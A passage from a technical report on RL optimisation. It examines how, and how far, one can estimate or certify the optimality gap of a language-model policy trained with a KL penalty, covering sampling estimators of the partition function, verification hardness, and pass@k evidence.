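If V̂* is exact, the best policy makes this error zero for every response. With N = 8, a 7-billion-weight model trained on MATH with this method scored 76.2 percent on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.4 for PPO and 73.2 for GRPO. Training took 11 hours instead of about 20.

An estimate that is good enough for training may still be useless for measuring the gap. Brantley and colleagues computed V̂* with β = 0.5 but trained the policy with β = 0.001. For a prompt with p = 1 percent, the best value is 0.03 when β = 0.5 and 0.995 when β = 0.001. Subtracting the policy's score from V̂* would therefore not give the policy's distance from the optimum of its training objective.

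They chose the larger β to get smoother estimates, and the arithmetic supports that choice. With p = 1 percent, all 8 reference responses fail 92 percent of the time. The average estimate is 0.023 at β = 0.5, where the true value is 0.031, but only 0.06 at β = 0.1, where the true value is 0.54.

In their tests, lowering the β used for V̂* improved the training reward until β reached 1/8. They suggest that smaller values may hurt because the resulting target is one the model cannot realistically achieve. If so, the problem is the gap between the best of all policies and the best policy the network can represent, which V* does not measure.

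Raising N from 1 to 32 steadily reduced the training error, but accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at about N = 8. Dropping every prompt whose 8 reference responses all failed cut training time by 28 percent without lowering accuracy. This filter is a reasonable way to save computation, but if it were used when measuring the gap, it would remove 92 percent of the prompts with p = 1 percent, each of which has a best value of 0.54 at β = 0.1.

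The theory behind A*-PO assumes that the reference policy's pass rate is above some positive number on every prompt. Its guarantee includes a term for the error in V̂*. With β = 0.5, N = 8, 7,500 prompts and 95 percent confidence, that term is about 2.8, ignoring constant factors, although the reward cannot exceed 1.

### When every sample fails

With β = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁶, the best policy solves the problem 99.8 percent of the time and V* is 0.31. If a developer draws 1,000 responses from the reference, there is a 99.9 percent chance that none succeeds, and the estimate of V* is then exactly 0. If the policy has not yet moved from the reference, its value is also almost 0, so the estimated gap is 0 when the true gap is 0.31.

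In the rare batch with one success, the estimate is 0.65. The estimate is never near the true value, and its average over many batches is less than 0.001. Estimates of log Z are too low on average because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The estimated gap therefore tends to be too small, which could lead a developer to stop training too early. If training finds the solution, J_β(π) may reach 0.31 while the estimate of V* is still 0. The estimated gap is then negative, and the developer will know that the estimate of V* was too low.

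A developer can still compute a valid upper limit on V*. After n failures and no successes, p is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 failures and β = 0.05, this gives V* ≤ 0.71, which is not very informative. To lower the limit to 0.05, the developer would need about 850 million responses to this one prompt, all of them failures.

A stronger penalty makes the task easier. If β is at least 1/log n, then n failures imply that V* is at most about 1.4β. With 1,000 samples, β must be at least 0.145, and at that value the limit on V* is about 0.2. With a million samples, β must be at least 0.072, and the limit is about 0.1. However, under a stronger penalty the best policy may be only slightly better than the reference, as in the first row of the table.

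### The number of samples

Estimating Z from reference responses is a case of *importance sampling*, in which samples from one distribution stand in for samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the number of samples needed is about

e^KL(π*‖π_ref).

Fewer samples usually give an estimate that is too low. For p = 1 percent and β = 0.1, the divergence is 4.6 nats and the formula gives 95 samples. For p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, the divergence is 13.8 nats and the formula gives about 960,000 samples. Both sample counts are close to 1/p, the average number of attempts needed to get the first success.

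The margin above 1/p matters in practice, because with exactly 1/p samples the chance of seeing no success is still 37 percent. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for rare events. Plain sampling estimates a shrinking probability p reliably only if the number of samples multiplied by p grows without limit.

For a reward model, Z depends on every score the model might give, not on a single pass rate that could be estimated. If the best policy, π*, has a divergence of 30 nats from the reference policy, the formula gives about 10¹³ samples per prompt. The developer does not know this divergence in advance, because it depends on π*.

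The samples may not show that there are too few of them. A common check is to estimate the variance of the result from the same samples and stop sampling when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, however hard the problem is, this check is very likely to pass by some sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. In the example with 1,000 failures, every response has the same weight, so the estimated variance is zero.

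They propose another check of whether the sample is large enough. It takes the largest weight as a share of the total, averages this share over repeated batches, and passes if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. The check worked well in their examples, but they also give a counterexample in which one rare point holds half of the target distribution. The prompt with p = 10⁻⁶ behaves the same way. In batches of 1,000, the average share is about 0.002, so the check passes although the estimate is almost always 0.

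### Bounds from both sides

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) gives lower and upper bounds on log Z. The upper bound gives a certificate of how far, at most, a policy is from optimal.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* generates many responses in parallel. After each token, it copies promising partial responses and discards others, using a learned *twist function* to predict how well each is likely to end. Multiplying the average weights from every step gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average, even if the twist function is poor. A good twist function reduces the number of parallel responses needed for an accurate estimate.

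The simplest case, with one complete response and no copying, explains why the bounds have opposite signs. Let q be any policy used for sampling, and give each response the weight

w(y) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / q(y|x).

The average of log w depends on where the responses come from:

- with responses from q, it is log Z − KL(q‖π*)
- with responses from π*, it is log Z + KL(π*‖q).

The first average is too low because q may miss responses that are likely under π*. Sampling from π* tends to produce these responses, and their weights are large where q rarely gives them. The full method uses the same idea with K parallel responses. For the upper bound, one of them must be an exact sample from π*, and the algorithm keeps at least one copy of it at every step. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows.

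For the prompt with p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, using 1,000 reference responses and no copying gives a lower bound on V* of less than 0.001. Replacing one of the responses with an exact sample from π*, which is almost certainly correct, gives an upper bound of about 0.65. The true value is 0.31. These bounds hold for averages over many runs, so the estimate from a single run can fall on the wrong side of the true value. However, the upper estimate of log Z is more than 3 nats too low in at most 5 percent of runs.

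The exact sample is hard to get. One method is *rejection sampling*, which draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. With 0-or-1 rewards, this accepts every correct response and very few wrong ones. In this example it needs about a million draws, and the developer could use those draws to estimate p directly. With a reward model, r_max is usually unknown.

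For some tasks, ordinary generation produces exact samples. If a language model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the distribution of openings that lead to the last 10. Zhao and colleagues used this for an *infilling* task, in which a model has to write 15 tokens that lead into a given ending. They used rejection sampling for two other tasks, in which they trained GPT-2 Medium to continue the words "I bought this" as a one-star review and a smaller model to write toxic stories.

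In all three tasks β is effectively 1, so the divergence KL(π‖π*) equals the optimality gap. The table gives this gap for PPO and two alternatives. *Distributional policy gradient* (DPG) also trains a policy directly, but minimises KL(π*‖π) instead. *Contrastive twist learning* trains twist functions and uses them to adjust the base model's token probabilities.

| Task | PPO | DPG | Contrastive twist learning |
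|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Infilling, average of 2,000 endings | 19.37 | 13.27 | 23.93 |

PPO came closest to the optimum on the toxic stories. On the reviews, its average gap was nearly twice that of contrastive twist learning, though its results varied by about 0.3. On infilling, it was about 6 nats further from the optimum than DPG, which could learn from exact samples while PPO learned only from its own samples. If the two methods trained comparable networks, PPO's network could have closed at least those 6 nats of its gap. The models were small, the texts were short, and all three tasks had exact samples.

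### A shortcut that fails

The formula for π* suggests a test that does not need Z. For each response, compute

c(y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

At the optimum, c(y) equals β log Z for every response y. A developer could sample some responses to a prompt and compare their values of c. A difference between any two shows that the policy is not optimal, but the policy may still be far from optimal even if all the sampled values match.

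Suppose a policy gives only responses from a subset that holds 1 percent of π*'s probability, in the same proportions as π*. A maths model might do this if it had learned only one of many ways to solve a problem. Each of these responses is then 100 times as likely as under π*, so c equals β log Z − β log 100 for all of them. The policy passes the test perfectly, but its gap is β log 100, or 0.46 at β = 0.1. The shared value of c is too low by the same amount, but only someone who already knows log Z could notice.

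A real language model gives every text some probability, so exact agreement over all texts would prove that it is optimal, but a sample cannot establish exact agreement. If the policy gives responses outside the subset a total probability of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 responses will include none of them 99.9 percent of the time, and the gap is still 0.46.

Estimating Z with samples from the trained policy instead of the reference has the same weakness. With those 1,000 samples, the estimate of β log Z would equal J_β(π) exactly, so the estimated gap would be zero. By the formula of Chatterjee and Diaconis, a reliable estimate would take about 820,000 samples.

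### Training without an accurate Z

Several training methods include Z in their loss, but they use estimates of it, so a developer can't read the exact missing number from the software. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) describes one method that learns β log Z with a value model, and proposes estimating it from sampled responses instead. *FlowRL* (2025) adds a small, randomly initialised network that predicts log Z from the prompt, and reports better maths results than PPO and GRPO.

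The learned values are not reliable measurements, though. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced FlowRL's predictions with random numbers, and average accuracy went from 35.6 to 36.2 percent. They argue that the small network has to learn a complicated quantity from scratch within a few hundred updates, so its output is close to noise for most of training. In the FlowRL training log they examined, the gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps.

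Their own method replaces the network with the average of c(y) over the current group of responses, up to a factor of β. This makes training much more stable, but the average cannot be used to measure the gap. The average of c(y) over a policy's own responses is J_β(π) by definition, so using it as β log Z gives a gap of zero for every policy, apart from sampling noise.

The method used to train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models approximates β log Z with the policy's average reward. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is accurate only when the penalty is strong. For p = 1 percent and β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.01, but β log Z is 0.54.

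They also prove that the substitution amounts to adding a second penalty on large changes in probability, which makes updates more cautious when the average reward is low. In their analysis, the method is less sensitive to sampling error than one that estimates Z directly, and in maths experiments it was more stable and performed better than GRPO. A developer who only wants a better policy therefore has good reason not to estimate Z accurately.

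### Recipes without a penalty

The Kimi method penalizes distance from the latest policy rather than from a fixed reference, so the best policy in the formula is only the target for the next step. If every step reached its target exactly, K steps with penalty strength β would have the same result as one step from the original reference with strength β/K. For example, a thousand steps at β = 1 would be equivalent to one step at β = 0.001. The original reference therefore restricts the policy less as training continues, and the optimum for the whole run approaches the optimum for the reward alone.

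Brantley and colleagues kept a fixed reference in their PPO and GRPO baselines but gave the penalty a weight β of only 0.0001, and they ran another baseline with no penalty. At that weight, V* is 0.9995 for a prompt that the reference policy solves 1 percent of the time, and still 0.77 for one it would solve once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. V* is 0 for a prompt where no response can pass the check, but no feasible number of samples can distinguish that prompt from the one with a V* of 0.77. The only safe upper limit on V* is therefore close to 1, and the certificate is again roughly 1 minus the pass rate.

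At β = 0 the formula for π* no longer applies. Every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however it divides probability among the correct responses. A developer could still evaluate a finished policy under a stronger penalty chosen afterwards, but the result would mostly reflect how far the policy had moved. For example, a policy that always succeeds and is 50 nats from the reference has a value of −4 at β = 0.1.

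The identity has another use that does not require training with a penalty. Since J_β(π) is at most V* for every β, any policy within D nats of the reference has a pass rate of at most

V* + β × D,

and the developer can choose the β that makes this smallest. For a prompt with p = 1 percent and D = 1, the best choice is about 0.25, and the limit is 36 percent. If a policy has moved 1 nat and solves the problem 35 percent of the time, no other policy that has moved as little can do much better. The limit reaches 100 percent once D is log(1/p), or 4.6 nats for this prompt.

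## Could there be a cheap test of optimality?

The certificates described so far need either a task small enough to list in full or a starting model that succeeds often enough to measure. Someone may invent a better one, but a short proof shows that no efficient test works for every reward if its only information about the reward comes from submitting responses and reading their scores. The proof doesn't cover tests that also use the reward model's weights or an assumption about the form of the reward. The theorems about those tests are weaker, and some of them are encouraging.

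### Finding a good response and ruling out a better one

A developer can show that a good policy exists by producing it and measuring its score, but to show that no better policy exists, they would have to make a claim about every response nobody has tried.

Suppose a policy always gives a response worth 0.6, every other response is worth less, and the highest possible reward is 1. A test scores n of the N possible responses and reports whether the gap is below 0.1. If the reward of one response, chosen at random, is then raised to 1, the true gap becomes 0.4. The test finds this response with probability at most n/N. Otherwise it receives the same scores as before and gives the same report. To be right at least 95 percent of the time in both situations, the test has to score at least 90 percent of all responses. With responses of 1,000 tokens, that means 90 percent of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts. The proof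 holds however the test chooses its responses and however much computation it does between them.

Sampling from the model works much better than this when the model sometimes gives the better response. But if the model gives it with probability 10⁻⁶, a developer who draws 100,000 samples will miss it 90 percent of the time. To rule out a better response with at least that probability, with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs about 3 million samples for a single prompt, or 3 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens per sample. Doing this for 1,000 prompts, with 95 percent confidence that all the results are correct, takes about 10 trillion tokens. Even then, the developer would know only that the model's total probability of giving a better response is below one in a million. The best policy might still give one every time.

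The argument probably also applies to the best policy the network can represent, at least for one prompt at a time. A few training examples are usually enough to make a large network give a chosen response to a chosen prompt. Whether the argument holds over thousands of prompts is less clear, because learning one response may interfere with another.

### Stopping rules for choosing the best option

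Statisticians study how many samples this kind of guarantee requires in a problem called *best-arm identification*. Each of n options, or "arms", has an unknown average reward, and each trial of an option returns a noisy sample of its reward. The task is to pick the best option and decide when to stop sampling.

*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) describes a rule that compares the option that looks best so far with each rival. Sampling stops when the data are enough to statistically reject, for every rival, the hypothesis that it is better. Ruling out a rival requires trying it, so the number of samples needed grows with the number of options. This growth comes from the problem rather than the rule. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) combines the rule with an efficient sampling plan and proves that, as the permitted error probability shrinks,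 the number of samples used matches a lower bound that applies to every method.

Finding a good option can be far cheaper than verifying it, as Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, showed. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 options are better than the rest by 0.1, and that the noise has a variance of 1. Ignoring constants, an algorithm can find one of the good options with about

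(10,000 / 100) × (1 / 0.1²) = 10,000 samples,

because it needs to examine only about 100 options before it meets a good one. Verifying the choice takes about 10,000 × (1 / 0.1²), or a million samples, because every option needs a test.

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson also ran a simulation based on readers' ratings of 9,061 entries in a *New Yorker* caption contest. A standard algorithm needed several million ratings to certify that its chosen caption was within about 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own algorithm, which does not certify its choice, found good captions several orders of magnitude faster than the standard one did. Training a language model is also a search for a good policy without verifying that it is close to optimal, so a developer may already have a nearly optimal policy and be unable to prove it.

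### Rewards that a known network computes

The argument from hidden responses assumes that a test can only query the reward. The developer of a reward model also has its weights, and might be able to work out the highest possible score from them.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied essentially this problem for transformers, the type of network behind language models and most reward models. They asked whether any text within a given length limit gets a score of at least c from a given network, and proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. It is in NP because a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer when given the text that reaches the score. "Complete" means that it is as hard as any problem in NP, so a fast general method for it would also solve thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has a fast method.

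A certificate must show the opposite, that *no* text reaches c. Such questions belong to a class called coNP. A single text that reaches c refutes the claim, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof when the claim is true. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are, then for some networks even someone who knew the maximum could not give a short proof of it.

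Logic puzzles show where the difficulty comes from. Take the condition "a or b or not c", where each letter is 1 for true and 0 for false. A single unit of a network can compute max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such unit per condition can output a score of 1 minus the number of failed conditions. Scoring a proposed solution is easy, but the highest possible score is 1 only if some solution meets every condition, and finding out whether one does means solving the puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built on this idea, with puzzles of up to 100 variables. The answers are known in advance, so the organisers can use the problems to catch errors in verification software.

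These hardness proofs use simplified networks. Sälzer and colleagues assumed *hardmax* attention, where each position in the text draws only on the positions with the highest relevance scores. They left open whether the results hold for the softmax attention of real models. They also proved that without a limit on text length the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer it for every network. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) showed that the problem remains extremely hard for another simplified transformer even when its arithmetic has fixed precision, partly because the shortest text that such a network accepts can be enormously long. Developers limit the length of responses, so the NP result is the most relevant to them.

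Worst-case hardness does not imply that a reward model trained on human comparisons is one of the hard cases. Some verifiable rewards seem more likely to be hard. If the reward is 1 for a valid proof of a theorem, then determining whether a failing policy could do better on that prompt means determining whether the theorem has a proof of at most 1,000 tokens.

### What verification software can prove

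Software can already prove limits on the output of small networks. A *verifier* takes a network and a region of possible inputs and computes a range guaranteed to contain every output. Several leading tools do this by enclosing each unit's output between two linear functions and combining these enclosures layer by layer. If the range is too wide, the tool splits the input region and bounds each piece separately. As in the workshop example, every valid enclosure gives an upper bound, and more work gives a tighter one.

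The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe show the scale at which researchers test these tools. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million weights, but each question about it concerns changes to the pixels of a single image. A benchmark on the safety of control systems covers every possible state, but its networks have at most about 4,000 weights and between two and six inputs. The vision transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and each pixel may change by only 1/255 of its range. For text, the tools check a classifier with about 4,000 weights that reads 30 numbers summarising a sentence. Those numbers come from a separate language model that the proof does not cover.

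*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) identifies softmax attention as the reason transformers remain harder to verify than other networks. Attention takes a weighted average whose weights are a softmax of relevance scores, and a verifier has only an interval for each score. The paper shows how to find the exact minimum of this average when each score can lie anywhere in its interval, which takes less than a tenth of a second in small experiments. The bound for a whole network can still be loose, because the method treats the scores as independent when they all depend on the same text. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), researchers have addressed transformer verification only "sparingly so far".

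A crude upper bound on the score takes a fraction of a second to compute, even for a very large reward model. The score is usually a weighted sum, w·h, where h is the list of numbers in the network's last layer and w is the list of weights. Many networks first rescale h to a fixed length. If h has 4,096 entries and a length of √4,096 = 64, no text can score more than 64 times the length of w. But if h pointed in a random direction, a typical score would be only about the length of w, so the bound is probably far too high to be useful. Tighter, useful bounds may exist that nobody has found, and the worst-case theorems do not rule them out for any particular network.

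### The cost of poor coverage

How hard it is to find a rare response depends on the starting model. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) quantified this for training with a KL penalty. They used a *coverage coefficient*, C, which is the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy. With a 0-or-1 reward, C is about 100 for a prompt that the reference policy solves 1 percent of the time (with β = 0.1), and about a million for one that it solves once in a million attempts (with β = 0.05).

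The theorem concerns policies whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β), where φ is a list of d features of the response. The training algorithm may draw responses from any policy of this form. In the worst case, it has to score at least an eighth of all possible responses or else draw at least

min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C }

responses, up to a constant factor. With β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the first two terms are both about 22,000. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, they are about 72 billion, so the coverage coefficient will often be the smallest of the three.

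The proof again uses a problem with one hidden good response, which the reference policy rarely gives. An algorithm can find it by guessing weights close to the right ones, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or by drawing from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about C draws.

Foster and colleagues also designed an algorithm that needs a number of draws polynomial in C. In its first phase, it requests scores only for responses whose features differ enough from those of the responses it has already scored, so the number of scores it needs depends on d and not on C. Linear structure can therefore greatly reduce the number of scores needed, but the number of draws still depends on coverage.

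A stronger structural assumption also reduces the computation needed. If the value of each partial response under the best penalised policy is linear in known features, the computation needed by another algorithm from the same paper depends on coverage per token instead of per response. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the coverage coefficient is more than 10⁴⁵ for the whole response but only 1.1 for a single token. Nobody knows whether the values of partial responses in a real language model have this form.

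The lower bound applies to algorithms that have to return a good policy. Foster and colleagues do not prove that it is equally hard to compute a certificate, which only has to be a number.

### Estimating the best value without finding the best policy

In some problems, the value of the best policy can be estimated from fewer samples than it takes to find a policy that good. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (2019) proves this for certain settings in tasks such as choosing a treatment for each patient, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features.

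A case with two treatments shows how this is possible. Suppose each treatment's average reward over all patients is zero, and the difference between their rewards follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Always choosing the better treatment then earns s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, on average. After a suitable rescaling of the features, s is the length of the unknown weight vector, so the vector's direction does not matter. Each sample gives a very noisy estimate of the whole vector, and the dot product of the estimates from two different samples is an unbiased estimate of its squared length. A thousand samples form 499,500 pairs, and averaging over these pairs removes much of the noise.

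With K treatments and d features, this approach takes about K√d/ε² samples to estimate the best value to within ε, compared with about d/ε² to learn a good policy. For two treatments, 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, that is 20,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The original result required normally distributed features. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many other distributions, although the number of samples then grows exponentially as ε shrinks. The paper also gives a practical method for estimating an upper bound on the best value, which is what a certificate needs, from about √d/ε² samples. The bound holds for general distributions and is tight for normal ones.

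This is the best evidence that a test that needs few samples is possible in principle, but Lee and colleagues also show how much it depends on structure. Without shared features, estimating the best value takes as many samples as finding the best option. Even with linear rewards, the reduction in samples can disappear if some combination of features hardly ever varies in the data. A rare good response causes the same problem, because the feature that makes it good may never appear in a sample.

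Language models also have far more options than a doctor choosing between treatments. If the scores of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would be about 150 standard deviations above the average. For a reward between 0 and 1, an upper bound calculated this way would usually be well above 1.

### Which assumptions a developer can check

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson give a small example of how an assumption can shorten a test. A list contains some ones followed by zeros, and the task is to find where the ones stop. If the list has a million entries, someone who knows it has this form can find the place by binary search in about 20 steps, while someone who doesn't has to read every entry to be sure. But verifying the assumption takes as much work as doing the test without it.

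A reward model that computes w·h is linear in its last-layer features h, but the developer, who already knows w, still has to find out which values of h a text can produce. For a verifiable reward, the developer could fit a linear predictor of correctness to sampled responses and measure its error on new ones. A small error supports the assumption that the reward is linear for responses the model often gives. But if the predictor is wrong about one correct response that the model gives once in a million attempts, the average squared error rises by at most about a millionth, while that response may raise the best achievable reward on the prompt from 0 to 1.

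When rewards are 0 or 1, the pass rate puts an upper bound on the coverage coefficient, as it did on the mismatch ratio in the convergence theorems. A developer can therefore check the coverage assumption on any prompt that the reference policy sometimes solves. If every attempt fails, the coefficient could be anything up to its general limit of e^(1/β).

For other rewards, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines a coefficient D that describes how far conclusions from samples extend to other responses. If two candidate reward functions differ by 0.01 on typical responses from the reference policy, they differ by at most 0.01 × D on any response. For linear rewards with d features, a reference policy designed for the purpose can reduce D to about √d, which is 64 for 4,096 features. The two functions could then still differ by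 0.64 on some response. Developers do not design their starting models to reduce D, so the real D may be much larger. They can compute the contribution of any response they have, but D is a maximum over all responses, so finding it requires the original search.

Steier recommends estimating coverage before relying on a guarantee, for instance from the ratio of the probabilities that two policies give to the same response. Computing that ratio requires both policies, and here one of them is the unknown optimum. Many guarantees for large state spaces also assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that updating any value function in the chosen class produces another function in the class. Steier calls this condition "rarely checkable in practice".

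If similar responses always had similar rewards, a developer could score a grid of responses and bound the rewards of all the responses in between. Suppose a response is described by numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward never changes by more than the largest change in any of them. With one number, five well-placed points are enough to bound every reward to within 0.1. With 30 numbers, it takes 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, points. In maths and code, similar responses can get very different rewards, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Scores from a reward model may vary more gradually. Testing pairs of similar responses could disprove a claimed limit on how much the scores vary, but it couldn't prove one, however many pairs were tested. A tool for verifying neural networks could prove such a limit, though so far only for networks much smaller than a reward model.

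None of these theorems establishes how hard it is to bound the value of the best policy that a particular large network can represent. This seems at least as hard as the problems above, because a test would have to consider every setting of the weights as well as every text, but that has not been proven. The developer has complete information about the network, the prompts and often the reward. A proof that used all of this information could, in principle, show that one model was close to the best policy its network can represent without contradicting any of the results above.

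## What can more sampling or more training reveal?

Any policy π′ that earns more than the current policy π on the same prompts gives a lower bound on the optimality gap:

gap ≥ J(π′) − J(π).

It doesn't matter how the developer found π′ or how much computation the search took. A search that finds no better policy leaves the bound at zero, whether or not the trained policy is optimal.

### Best-of-n sampling

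The easiest way to build a better policy is to sample more from the current one. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward. This procedure assigns a probability to each response, so it is also a policy. If single responses have an average reward of 0.40 and the best of 16 averages 0.70, the current policy's average reward is at least 0.30 below that of the optimal policy.

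The bound may not apply to the best policy the network can represent, because best-of-16 uses the scoring rule as well as the network. On a maths test the scoring rule contains the answer key, and perhaps no setting of the weights can do as well without it. A developer can test how much of the 0.30 the network can gain on its own by training it to imitate the kept responses and then scoring single responses on fresh prompts. If they average 0.55, the original policy was at least 0.15 below the best the network can represent.

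Under a KL penalty, best-of-n also has a cost, because it moves away from the model it samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that its KL divergence from that model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. Researchers had commonly treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model produces two responses equally often, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is individually rare and no two have the same reward. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is at most 0.0005.

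When the penalty is measured from the sampled model itself, the penalised gap is at least 0.30 − 1.84β. At β = 0.1 this is 0.12, and above about β = 0.16 the bound is no longer informative. A trained policy has usually moved away from the reference policy, so the bound needs a correction:

penalised gap ≥ 0.30 − β × (1.84 + D).

Here D is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the kept responses minus its average over all sampled responses. A developer can estimate D from the two networks' log-probabilities.

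Best-of-n sampling reveals little of the gap when good responses are rare. In the two-response example with p = 0.001, the best of 16 samples succeeds 1.6 percent of the time. The lower bound on the gap is therefore about 0.015, although the true gap is 0.999.

### The best experience of a run

The final policy may rarely repeat some of the best responses generated during training. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, measures this with *practical sub-optimality*, the average return of the best 5 percent of episodes generated during the run minus the average return of the learned policy. One version uses episodes from the whole run, and another uses only recent ones.

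Berseth applied it to simulated robots and video games, with four random seeds per experiment. The algorithms were PPO and DQN, which learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. On HalfCheetah, the best episodes were hardly better than the learned policy. Across five Atari games, both algorithms reached only a little over 30 percent of the performance of their best experience. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hard to find, DQN's average score stayed near zero even though it had generated many high-scoring episodes. Overall, the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policies.

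In many of the experiments, more training did not shrink the difference. A bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations raised the scores, but it raised the score of the best experience even more. The difference also grew with larger networks.

Some of these differences may be due to luck. Suppose a game pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, whatever the player does. The best 5 percent of episodes average 1 and the policy averages 0.5, so the estimated gap is 0.5 when the true gap is zero. Berseth acknowledges that the measure can overestimate the gap, so he repeated the analysis in games without randomness. In those games, replaying the actions of the best episode gives the same score, so replaying them is a real policy and the lower bound is valid. The trained policies still struggled to match that score.

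Berseth did not test language models, but many language-model tasks can be replayed this way. If an answer to a maths problem passes an automatic check once, the same text will pass every time. This does not hold for an agent whose results depend on a changing website. A developer could record which training prompts have ever received a correct response. Suppose 70 percent of them have, and the current pass rate is 0.5. A policy that always repeated the recorded successes would earn at least 0.7. The current policy is therefore between 0.2 and 0.5 below the best possible policy on those prompts. The uncertainty comes entirely from the 30 percent that the run has never solved.

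A large network could probably memorise the recorded answers. That would be little evidence of how well it could do on new prompts, which is usually what the developer wants to know.

### Pass@k before and after training

With 0-or-1 rewards, the average reward of best-of-k is called *pass@k*. It is the probability that at least one of k responses to a prompt is correct, so pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. Researchers disagree about how reinforcement learning affects pass@k at large k, which matters for whether the starting model's samples can be used to estimate the optimum.

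Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a smaller starting model solved 23 with repeated sampling, while its trained version solved 19 of the same problems and no others.

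Some correct answers at large k could be lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 24 of the 25 problems that the starting model solved only rarely had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Guessing is a bigger concern on multiple-choice tests, where a model that picks at random among four options has a pass@16 of 99 percent.

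Yue and colleagues also proposed a measure of distance from the optimum, the *sampling efficiency gap*, which is the starting model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. They trained the same 7-billion-weight model with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and tested each version on 821 competition problems. The starting model's pass@256 was 69.1 percent and the trained models' pass@1 ranged from 23.8 to 28.1 percent, so the gaps were between 41 and 45 points.

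This number is a valid lower bound on the distance to the best of all policies, because a policy could always repeat the correct responses that the starting model found. But Yue and colleagues treat the starting model's pass@256 as an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can reach, and their own results show that the same network can exceed it. They compared a 7-billion-weight maths model with a version trained on solutions written by a stronger model, a method called *distillation*. The distilled version had a higher pass@k at every k they tested. It has the same architecture as the starting model, so the network could represent policies that solve problems the starting model did not.

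### Cases where training widened coverage

Other studies found that reinforcement learning itself can increase pass@k at large k. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-weight model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 samples, the trained model solved 96.3 percent of about 300 problems and its starting model 85.7 percent. The trained model solved more problems with 8 samples than the starting model did with 256. At 256 samples, it solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, so more samples from the starting model might have solved some of the 33.

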